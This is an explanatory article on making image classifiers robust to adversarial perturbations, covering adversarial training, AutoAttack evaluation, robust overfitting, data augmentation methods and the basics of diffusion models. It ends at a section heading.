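# Data augmentation with diffusion models and neural SDEs for adversarially robust classifiers

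## What does it mean for a classifier to be adversarially robust?

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on more examples than its designers collected. An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label such as "frog" or "truck". Its extra training examples may be flipped or cropped copies of the original photographs, or new pictures from a generative model. Generative models include diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images step by step, and neural stochastic differential equations (neural SDEs), which describe a randomly changing quantity with an equation whose terms come from a neural network. Engineers mostly use augmentation to raise accuracy on ordinary inputs, but researchers also use it for the harder task of making classifiers resist deliberate attack.

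Carefully chosen changes to a photograph's pixels, too small for a person to notice, can make a network mislabel a picture it had classified correctly. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. A classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that no such change exists, so its robustness depends on which changes are allowed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed to the security risk for face recognition, malware detection and self-driving cars. They also took this weakness as evidence that networks do not learn the underlying concepts in a robust way.

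### Perturbation budgets and norms

The perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually divides by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 steps, about 3.1% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, could become anything from 112 to 128. Researchers usually test robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

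A norm measures the combined size of many small changes as a single number. If an attacker changes the three values of a tiny picture by (6, −8, 0) steps, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 8, and the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the vector, √(36 + 64 + 0) = 10. For changes of (8, −8, 8), the ℓ∞ norm is still 8, but the ℓ2 norm rises to about 13.9. An ℓ∞ budget therefore limits each value separately, while an ℓ2 budget limits the total and lets the attacker concentrate most of the change on a few pixels.

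Most of the literature uses the budgets that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted in *RobustBench* for their public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. These are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Scores under different budgets are not comparable. For example, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The budgets are meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same, and Croce and colleagues call robustness at this scale necessary but not sufficient.

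### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label, and S the set of all perturbations δ within the budget. The loss L grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The inner part finds the perturbation of each image that raises the loss most, and the outer part finds weights that keep the loss low under those perturbations.

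Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇L shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so the step size α sets how far every value moves. The projection Π then moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit. For example, with a budget of 8/255, a colour value that began at 120 can rise to at most 128. If it is now at 127 and the step size is 2/255, a positive gradient moves it to 129, and the projection sets it back to 128. A negative gradient moves it to 125, which the projection leaves unchanged.

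After the last step, the training program updates the weights using the perturbed image instead of the original. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten PGD steps per image with this budget and step size, which is typical of recent work. They estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much compute as a regular one. Early results were modest. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against their own PGD attack.

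Making a classifier more robust also lowers its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that it gets right. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which the two conflict sharply. Inputs lie on a line, and the correct label flips at intervals as wide as the largest change an attacker can make. A classifier that labels every unaltered input correctly has a 100% error rate under attack, because the attacker can always move an input across the nearest flip. A classifier that labels every input "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker.

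Their training loss, TRADES, makes the exchange adjustable. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), with its weight β, the loss for one image is in essence:

$$L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image x. The second penalises any change in the network's predictions when x becomes a perturbed image x′, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It needs no label, so it can also be used on unlabelled images.

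A larger β makes a classifier more stable under attack but lowers its clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, who write β as 1/λ, trained a ResNet-18 (a mid-sized image network) on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255, and tested it with 20 steps of PGD. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack from 26.53% to 44.68% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01%. Raising it from 1 to 5 was a much worse tradeoff, adding about six points under attack, to 50.64%, and lowering clean accuracy by more than five, to 81.72%.

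### How to measure robust accuracy

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so evaluators attack the classifier and count the images it still classifies correctly. Every adversarial example the attack finds is real, but it may miss others that a stronger attack would find, so the count can overestimate robust accuracy but never underestimate it.

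*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two weaknesses in ordinary PGD. The first is the fixed step size, because the result depends heavily on its value and the loss tends to level off after a few iterations. The second is the cross-entropy loss, which most attacks maximise. When a network gives nearly all its probability to the correct label, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's raw output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, although it leaves every decision unchanged.

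Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a set of four attacks that need no tuning. Evaluators run them in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

- a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same scheme with a loss built as a ratio of score differences, so that a constant multiplier cancels out;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
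- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and searches at random, seeing only the network's output scores.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their set of attacks, on 49 published models without random components and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, by more than ten points in 13 of them. In one of the worst cases, a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack alone but 0.00% under the full set. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 44.75% to 44.04%. For recent adversarially trained models, Bartoldson and colleagues put the difference between a good PGD test and AutoAttack at about one point, which matters when rival methods differ by less.

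RobustBench evaluates its ℓ∞ and ℓ2 entries with AutoAttack and assumes an attacker who knows the model completely. Its maintainers admit only classifiers that have usable gradients, always return the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder to run, so evaluators have to build an attack for each one. The rules may bias the leaderboard, as Croce and colleagues conceded, and they exclude any network that injects random noise at test time. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) gives the same reason for the exclusion and adds that every competitive entry relies on adversarial training.

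AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even admissible models. One such model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.5% and Square Attack with 30 random restarts lowered to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because an attack that doesn't use gradients should not succeed where they failed.

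*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for perturbations up to 8/255, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust model reaches 75.28%. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best classifier not trained for robustness. Such gaps are partly due to older or smaller architectures. Bunzel tried to control for this by comparing each robust model with a standard model of the same or a closely related design, and still found a mean loss of 7.59 points in clean accuracy. Some researchers question how meaningful the last few points of robust accuracy are.

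### Four things that go by the name of robustness

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier provably labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. In Croce and Hein's tests, these bounds were close for one classifier of handwritten digits, with a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. The original evaluation had overestimated its robust accuracy at 96.38%. The bounds are usually much further apart, because certificates tend to understate robustness badly unless the designers trained the network with certification in mind. One common type of certificate comes from adding random noise to the input and taking a vote among the classifier's predictions, and it holds only at a stated confidence.

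Corruption robustness is accuracy on images degraded by effects such as noise, blur and fog, which no adversary chooses. Evaluators apply these effects to the test images, often visibly, and average the accuracy over types and severities. Tests of accuracy under distribution shift use undamaged images from outside the original dataset. Croce and colleagues used CIFAR-10.1, a new sample of similar photographs, and CINIC-10, which draws on another source.

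Good performance on one of these measures does not guarantee good performance on another. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented an earlier method that trains a network to keep its predictions stable when Gaussian noise is added to the image. The network reached 94.64% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but 20 steps of PGD reduced this to 0.15%. Training for stability under noise therefore gave almost no protection against the attack, though they did not report the network's accuracy on noisy images.

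Rough arithmetic shows why a network can withstand random noise but fail under an attack of the same size. Suppose a class score were a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values, with weights of equal size. If an attacker shifts every value in the harmful direction, all 3,072 changes add up. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, typically leaving the equivalent of about 55 changes, the square root of 3,072.

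Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy also tended to score better on shifted test sets. Adversarially trained models, particularly those trained for ℓ2 budgets, did much better on corrupted images. But models with higher robust accuracy often had higher clean accuracy too, so the correlation does not show how much robustness itself contributes.

### Robust overfitting

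Long training does surprisingly little harm to ordinary deep networks, but it makes adversarially trained ones less robust on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called this effect robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and tracked the error under a ten-step PGD attack on both training and test images. The error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the adversarial loss on the training images kept improving.

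The effect appeared in every case tested. Error under attack rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN, a set of house-number photos, and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, where training continued from a published model, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. The effect also occurred with TRADES.

Stopping training early was the most effective single remedy. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, measured the network's error under attack on them during training, and kept the version with the lowest error. For a ResNet-18, that version had 46.9% error under attack on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the best version chosen using the test set itself. Early stopping also made plain PGD training perform as well as TRADES, which means that much of the apparent progress in training algorithms since 2017 had come from the choice of when to stop training.

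Of the remedies Rice and colleagues tried, only adding more varied data clearly improved on early stopping. When they added 500,000 photographs, labeled by an existing classifier, and again kept the best version, the error under attack fell to 40.2%.

Half a million suitable photographs are rarely available, so researchers have looked for other sources of variety. The oldest approach transforms the existing images by flipping them, cropping them or blending two into one. A generative model trained on the same images can supply new samples. It can also be steered to produce images that fool a particular classifier, and researchers then add these to the training set with their correct labels. Some designers leave the data unchanged and add random noise inside the network. The most developed version of this approach writes the classifier itself as a neural SDE.

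## Why do flips, crops and mixed images add so little adversarial robustness?

Classical augmentation flips, crops and blends existing images. Most of these edits leave the correct label unchanged, so training on them teaches the network to give the same answer before and after the edit. This helps with ordinary test photographs, which differ from the training photographs in much the same ways, but it helps far less against an attacker, who makes different kinds of changes.

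### What the transformations do

The simplest edit, the horizontal flip, mirrors each photograph with a probability of one half and keeps the label, so the network learns to recognize a frog whichever way it faces. Pad-and-crop adds a border of 4 blank pixels to each side of a 32 × 32 picture, making it 40 × 40, and then cuts out a random 32 × 32 window. The window has 9 × 9 = 81 possible positions, so the object moves by up to 4 pixels in each direction and the network learns to ignore its exact position. Rotation turns the picture by a random angle, which teaches the network to ignore camera tilt.

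Cutout blanks out a square at a random place in the image, so the network can't rely on any single part of the object, such as a frog's eyes, and has to recognise it from what is left.

Mixup blends two images and their labels:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Suppose mixup blends a frog image with a truck image, and λ, the weight on the frog, is 0.7. If a pixel's red value is 200 in the frog image and 100 in the truck image, its blended value is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The new label is 70% frog and 30% truck. Mixup draws λ at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution. A small α usually gives a value near 0 or 1, so that one image dominates, and a large α gives more even blends. Mixup pushes the network's output to change steadily along the line between two examples. This is not an invariance in the strict sense, because the label changes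 along with the image.

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. A 16 × 16 patch covers a quarter of a 32 × 32 image, so a frog with a patch of truck gets the label 75% frog and 25% truck. The network learns to recognise objects from partial views.

AutoAugment uses reinforcement learning to search for the combination of rotations, colour changes and other basic edits that gives the highest clean accuracy. RandAugment does away with most of the search. It picks a few edits at random from a fixed pool and applies them all at one shared strength. (Two related schemes, AugMix and DeepAugment, aim at corruption robustness.)

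### Why a flip doesn't constrain the network near an image

Flips, crops and mixing change pixel values far more than the attacker can. If a pixel on the left of a photograph has a red value of 200 and its counterpart on the right has 60, a flip changes both by 140 steps, while the standard ℓ∞ budget allows 8. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel causes similar jumps wherever a bright area meets a dark one. The edited images therefore lie well outside the region the attacker can reach from the original. Training on them constrains the network's predictions at a few distant points but does little to constrain them close to each point.

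Even perfect invariance would not help. Suppose a network f always gives the same answer to an image and its mirror image, and an attacker has found a perturbation δ that makes it mislabel x. Then

$$f(\mathrm{flip}(x)+\mathrm{flip}(\delta))=f(\mathrm{flip}(x+\delta))=f(x+\delta)$$

so the mirrored perturbation also fools the network on the mirrored image. A flip only rearranges pixels, so both perturbations have the same norm. The invariance gives the attacker a second adversarial example and rules out neither.

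Mixup can produce images within the budget. With λ = 0.97, no colour value changes by more than 0.03 × 255, or about 7.7 steps. But mixup moves the image towards another photograph, whereas an attacker searches a space of 3,072 dimensions for the direction that raises the loss most.

### Augmentation without adversarial training

Several papers had credited mixup and CutMix with making ordinary networks harder to attack. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, pointed out that all of these papers had combined the new methods with flips and similar edits, so nobody could tell which had helped. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without adversarial training, using mixup, CutMix, Cutout, images from a diffusion model, and a variant of mixup that blends the network's internal representations. They tested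 each method both alone and with a "classic" set of flips, rotations and colour changes, and varied the share of augmented images from 10% to 100%.

Used alone, CutMix and both kinds of mixup made the networks clearly easier to attack than no augmentation did, and Cutout made them slightly easier to attack. CutMix also raised clean accuracy. The harm from mixup and CutMix grew with the share of augmented images. The classic set made networks much harder to attack, and according to the researchers' summary, no combination did better than the classic set alone.

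This result, which seems to favour flips and rotations, comes from weak attacks. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues chose budgets of 1/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.1 in ℓ2, an eighth and a fifth of the usual sizes, because they were just large enough to show differences. Even so, the networks in their CIFAR-10 plots misclassify roughly 50% to 95% of attacked images. Classical edits therefore appear to help ordinary networks tolerate slightly larger perturbations, but nowhere near the standard budget.

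Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also sampled random points at the attacker's maximum distance from each test image. On CIFAR-10, predictions changed at no more than about 1% of these points, even for networks that misclassified most attacked images. Networks whose predictions changed at more of these points tended to be more vulnerable to attack.

### First attempts with adversarial training

Adversarial training constrains the classifier around each image, which classical augmentation does not do. Augmentation could still help by making the training set harder to memorise, which should reduce robust overfitting. Basic augmentation clearly helps. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a wide residual network with 36 million weights on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was 42.27% with no augmentation and 53.66% with pad-and-crop. Researchers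 disagree about whether more elaborate augmentation improves on flips and crops.

Early experiments found that augmentation beyond flips and crops did not improve robustness. Rice and colleagues tried Cutout with squares 2 to 20 pixels wide and mixup with α from 0.2 to 2.0. At the best settings, a width of 14 and an α of 1.4, both methods only matched flips and crops with early stopping. Mixup prevented much of the overfitting, since the error on attacked test images kept falling throughout training, but the error never fell below what early stopping had achieved. Two other groups also reported in 2020 that further augmentation did not help. Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix, used in the ordinary way, reached about the same best robust accuracy during training as pad-and-crop.

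### CutMix with averaged weights

Rebuffi and colleagues noticed that CutMix and mixup changed the course of training even though they did not raise its peak. With pad-and-crop, robust overfitting set in as usual, while with CutMix or mixup robust accuracy stayed level. They suspected that this would matter if they tested an average of the network's weights over time instead of its latest weights. After each training step, the program updates the average θ′ with the current weights θ:

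$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\theta'+(1-\tau)\theta$$

They set τ to 0.999, so the average mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps, about ten passes through the training set at their batch size.

Rebuffi and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging weights by comparing it to an ensemble, a group of networks that pool their predictions. An ensemble improves on its members when they are about equally good but make different mistakes. The researchers compared three versions of the network from a single CutMix run. All three had similar robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. Averaging weights gives nearly the same result as pooling predictions if the network's output changes almost linearly as its weights move between versions, which the researchers assume is true of adversarially trained networks.

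Under pad-and-crop, robust overfitting makes the later versions worse, so including them makes the average worse. The effect of τ fits this account. With CutMix, averaging over a longer stretch of training always helped, while with pad-and-crop the best τ was 0.9925, which averages over a much shorter stretch. Pooling the predictions of two separately trained networks tested the ensemble idea more directly. It raised robust accuracy over a single network by 3.82 points with CutMix and 1.25 points with pad-and-crop.

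With averaging, CutMix raised robust accuracy at the 8/255 budget from 54.44% to 57.50%, and clean accuracy from 84.32% to 86.09%. In a network with 267 million weights, it raised robust accuracy from 57.17% to 60.07%, the best result without extra or generated data. Rebuffi and colleagues measured robust accuracy with two of the AutoAttack attacks and a third attack that targets several wrong labels in turn. The gain is much larger than the variation between runs. In an earlier version of the paper, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), they trained ten networks with each method and found spreads of 0.39 points for pad-and-crop and 0.24 for CutMix.

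The gain was smaller for a ResNet-18, whose robust accuracy rose from 50.52% to 52.28% while its clean accuracy fell by 2.55 points. On SVHN, CutMix raised robust accuracy by only half a point, probably because the house-number photographs already contain several digits and a pasted patch can add another.

Mixup with weight averaging added only 0.91 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it worked best at an α of 0.2, where the blends look much like one of the originals. Cutout and CutMix worked best with patches 20 pixels wide, which cover about 39% of the image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine local detail, while a patch leaves the detail intact on both sides of its border. They also found that AutoAugment and RandAugment raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, and they attribute this to both schemes having been tuned for ordinary classification.

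### Choosing edits for hardness and diversity

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, asked whether better-chosen edits could help without weight averaging. They studied two properties of edits, hardness and diversity. They adversarially trained a network without augmentation, then defined an edit's hardness as the network's robust accuracy on the original test images divided by its robust accuracy on the edited ones. The network scored 46.93% on the originals. Rotating the images by 12 degrees lowered this to about 35%, a hardness of 1.34, and a 31-degree rotation lowered it to about 15%, a hardness of 3.1.

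They then trained small networks with twelve different edits at up to seven levels of hardness. Harder edits generally reduced robust overfitting. Up to a point, they also raised robust accuracy, though they usually lowered clean accuracy. Beyond that point, both accuracies fell. Li and Spratling attribute this drop to the network's limited capacity. Adversarial training is already demanding, and a network that also has to fit heavily distorted images fits everything badly. For ordinary training, by contrast, earlier studies had recommended making augmentation as hard and diverse as possible.

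Making the edits more diverse had no such drawback. Li and Spratling kept hardness fixed and found that robust and clean accuracy both improved when they drew from ten kinds of edit instead of one, or let Cutout remove a different square each time instead of the same one. Varying the strength of an edit around a fixed average raised clean accuracy in nearly every case, but clearly raised robust accuracy for only three of the edits.

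They used these findings to design a new crop, Cropshift. It removes rows and columns from the edges and places the remaining rectangle at random in a blank frame of the original size. The strength sets the total number removed, so at strength 8 it might remove 3 columns from the left, 1 from the right and 4 rows from the top. In pad-and-crop, the object's position determines which part of the picture is lost, while Cropshift chooses the position and the lost part separately. Their full scheme, IDBH, applies a flip, Cropshift, one colour or shape edit, and a random blank rectangle, each with its own probability. They searched for the probabilities and strengths that gave the highest robust accuracy.

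The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack for an 18-layer residual network without weight averaging. "Best" is the version that scored highest under PGD during training, and "final" is the last one.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip and pad-and-crop | 82.50% | 48.21% | 42.46% |
| With Cutout | 83.35% | 49.18% | 47.75% |
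| With CutMix | 82.47% | 49.73% | 48.09% |
| With AutoAugment | 83.41% | 49.15% | 48.71% |
| IDBH, stronger setting | 83.96% | 50.74% | 49.99% |

Li and Spratling stress that the final IDBH network beats the best flip-and-crop network by 1.78 points, so IDBH no longer depends on early stopping. They picked the best version of each network using the test set, which slightly inflates the best result for every method but does not affect the results for the final networks. The best IDBH network beats the best flip-and-crop network by about 2.5 points and the best CutMix network by only one point. Replacing Cropshift with pad-and-crop inside IDBH reduced the gain by 0.59 points, so most of the gain came from the rest of IDBH.

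On the small network, IDBH raised robust accuracy by about one point, CutMix made no difference, and AutoAugment lowered it by about 2.5 points. On a network ten times as wide, IDBH raised robust accuracy from 53.42% to 55.83%, and to 57.70% with a milder setting and weight averaging. The best Cutout square was 8 pixels wide for the small network and 20 for the 18-layer one. An augmentation that fails on one network may therefore be too hard for that network.

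Later work has mostly followed this account. *AROID* (2023) trains a second model to choose edits for each image, with separate objectives for hardness and diversity. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) had already proposed training on one simple and several complex edits of each image together, so that the network sees more variety while still learning from images that look ordinary.

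Two studies tested RandAugment's edits individually and in combination to see whether diversity matters. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) used a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Only the contrast change improved robustness on its own, and three other edits clearly lowered it. Yet the full pool improved robustness, and it worked better with those three edits than without them. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) repeated the test on aerial images with many colour bands. Only rotation helped on its own, and only slightly, but robustness rose steadily as the pool grew. Both results support the idea that the benefit comes from diversity, though neither comes from the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark.

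### Why the published comparisons disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from testing with weak attacks. One group reported that AutoAugment eliminates robust overfitting and greatly improves robustness. Li and Spratling reproduced the improvement under ten-step PGD, but under the stronger AutoAttack the final network scored 48.71%, only half a point above the best flip-and-crop network. They also suspect that some researchers use "AutoAugment" to mean the whole procedure and others only its colour and shape edits.

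The order of mixing and attacking also matters. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) compared attacking a mixture of two clean images with mixing two attacked images. Mixing first gave more robustness but lower clean accuracy. The paper concluded that simply adding mixup, CutMix or Cutout to adversarial training does not improve robustness. The perturbation budget may matter too. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reported that robust overfitting is much milder at 2/255 than at 8/255, so a method that works by reducing overfitting probably helps less at small budgets.

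Differences in training settings also make it hard to compare results across studies. In *Enhance Diffusion to Improve Robust Generalization*, Sun, Sinha and Zhang (2023) collected the learning rates, batch sizes and weight decays (a penalty on large weights) from a series of adversarial training papers and found little agreement. (The "diffusion" in their title is random noise in training, not a diffusion model.) They warn that badly chosen settings can cancel out the benefit of a new method. In the two main positive studies, which both used flips or crops and averaged weights as a baseline, Rebuffi and colleagues got 50.52% robust accuracy from an 18-layer network and Li and Spratling got 49.18% from a similar one. The studies used different training losses, numbers of epochs and batch sizes, and slightly different attacks. Their baselines differ by 1.3 points, which is more than the advantage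 of IDBH over CutMix, so only comparisons within a single study carry much weight.

In experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues, extra photographs improved robustness far more than any of these edits. With 500,000 real photographs added to the training set, their 36-million-weight network reached 63.05% robust accuracy using only pad-and-crop, compared with 57.50% using CutMix without the added photographs. Combining CutMix with the added photographs lowered that network's accuracy to 62.06%, but raised a larger network's from 65.88% to 66.56%. They suggest that classical edits add less variety than new photographs because the edited images stay too close to the originals. Nearly all the mixup images they measured did so.

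## How do diffusion models and neural SDEs produce new training data?

A generative model learns the distribution of the training set and can sample new images from it that are not in the set. Diffusion models and neural SDEs both do this by simulating a quantity whose change over time is partly deterministic and partly random.

### Equations with a random term

A stochastic differential equation has two parts:

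$$dx=f(x,t)\,dt+g(t)\,dW$$

The drift f(x,t) is the rate at which x would change without any randomness. The noise term g(t)dW adds random changes whose size depends on g. W is Brownian motion, a random path whose next change does not depend on its earlier ones. Over a period Δt, W changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation √Δt. The square root appears because successive changes partly cancel.

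Computers simulate such an equation with the Euler–Maruyama method, which holds f and g constant for a short time and then updates them:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+f(x_k,t_k)\,\Delta t+g(t_k)\sqrt{\Delta t}\;z_k$$

Here z is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. Suppose x is how many degrees warmer a room is than its thermostat setting, the drift is −0.2x per hour, and g is 0.4. If the room is 3 degrees too warm, the drift changes x by −0.6 × 0.25 = −0.15 over a quarter-hour step. If z is 1.5, the noise adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.3, and x becomes 3.15. A second run with other draws gives a different path.

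Smaller steps bring the simulation closer to the true solution if the drift and noise terms change smoothly with x and grow at most linearly with it. *Variational Neural Stochastic Differential Equations with Change Points* (El-Laham, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives these conditions, which also matter when neural networks supply both terms.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

A diffusion model starts from an SDE that turns images into noise. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) showed in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* that two earlier families of image generators used discrete-time versions of such SDEs. Neither SDE has trainable parameters. The first has zero drift and only adds noise until it overwhelms the image. The second also shrinks the image slightly at each step. With a noise setting of 0.02, for example, each step multiplies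 every value by √0.98 and adds noise with variance 0.02, so values that start with variance 1 keep that variance.

After enough noise, the picture is practically indistinguishable from pure random noise, which a computer can draw directly. Generating an image means running the process backwards from such a draw. A result from 1982 gives the equation for this:

$$dx=\big[f(x,t)-g(t)^2\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\big]dt+g(t)\,d\bar W$$

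Time now runs from noisy to clean images, and W̄ is Brownian motion in that direction. The only unknown is the score, ∇ log p, where p is the probability density of noisy images at time t. For each colour value in a noisy image, the score gives the direction of change that makes the image more probable and the rate at which log p increases.

A second equation does the same job without random jolts:

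$$dx=\big[f(x,t)-\tfrac12\,g(t)^2\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\big]dt$$

Images that start from random noise and follow this equation have the same distribution at each time as images that follow the noisy one, though their individual paths differ. Under this equation, a given starting point always leads to the same final image.

Nobody can write down the score for photographs, so a neural network has to estimate it. During training, the program takes a clean image x₀, picks a noise level σ at random and adds noise σz. The score of the noisy image, given that it came from x₀, is simply −z/σ. For the version without drift, the network s therefore minimises

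$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(\sigma)\,\big\|\,s_\theta(x_0+\sigma z,\sigma)+z/\sigma\,\big\|^2\Big]$$

The weight λ, usually proportional to σ², stops the low noise levels from dominating the loss. The network receives only the noisy image, which could have come from many different clean ones. It minimizes the squared loss by outputting the average of their targets, weighted by how likely each clean image is given the noisy one. This average equals the score of the noisy distribution. Predicting the score is therefore equivalent to predicting the noise in an image, and so to removing it.

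### One sampling step by hand

Suppose each "image" is a single number, and the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Noise with standard deviation 1 raises the variance to 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The score of a normal distribution is the distance from the mean divided by the variance, with the sign reversed. If the sampler is at x = 4, the score is

$$-\frac{4-2}{1.25}=-1.6$$

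Adding σ² times the score to x gives the denoised estimate, 4 − 1.6 = 2.4. This is the average of all the clean values that could have produced 4. It is much closer to 2 than to 4 because the noise is twice as wide as the data and probably accounts for most of the distance between them.

With zero drift, the deterministic equation takes a simple form when σ itself serves as the clock:

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma}=-\sigma\,\nabla_x\log p_\sigma(x)=\frac{x-\text{denoised estimate}}{\sigma}$$

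At x = 4 the slope is (4 − 2.4)/1 = 1.6. An Euler step down to noise level 0.5 changes x by −0.5 × 1.6 = −0.8, from 4 to 3.2.

The exact answer is 2 + 2 × √(0.5/1.25) = 3.265. In this example, the deterministic equation keeps x the same number of standard deviations from the mean, so its distance of 2 from the mean shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation. At noise level zero, x reaches 2.894, which is slightly high but ordinary for the training distribution. The Euler step overshoots because the slope falls from 1.6 to 1.2 over the step. Averaging the two slopes gives 1.4 and a new x of 3.3, which roughly halves the error but requires evaluating the score a second time.

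A step of the noisy reverse equation moves x further, to make up for the fresh noise it adds. The noise variance falls from 1 to 0.25, so the step changes x by 0.75 × (−1.6) = −1.2, to 2.8, and then adds a random amount with a standard deviation of √0.75, about 0.87.

### FID and what it misses

For a CIFAR-10 picture, the sampler updates all 3,072 colour values at once and uses the network's estimate of the score. The estimate and the finite steps both introduce errors. Researchers usually judge the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They pass real and generated images through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and record the activity of one of its last layers. Then they compare the mean m and covariance Σ of these features for the two sets:

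$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m_r-m_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, the FID reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations, so a lower value means a closer match. If the feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 on real images, and mean 5.5 and standard deviation 1.5 on generated ones, the FID is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

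Generated images can be flawed in several ways that do not change their FID. If a feature is always −1 or +1 on real images, with equal frequency, and follows a standard normal distribution on generated ones, it contributes zero to the FID because the means and standard deviations match. A generator that copied its training images would also score almost perfectly against them, although the copies would add nothing to a training set. FID does not depend on labels either, so labeling every frog as a truck would leave it unchanged. Because FID measures only differences in Inception's features, a low score does not guarantee that an image set makes a classifier more robust.

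### From two thousand evaluations to 35

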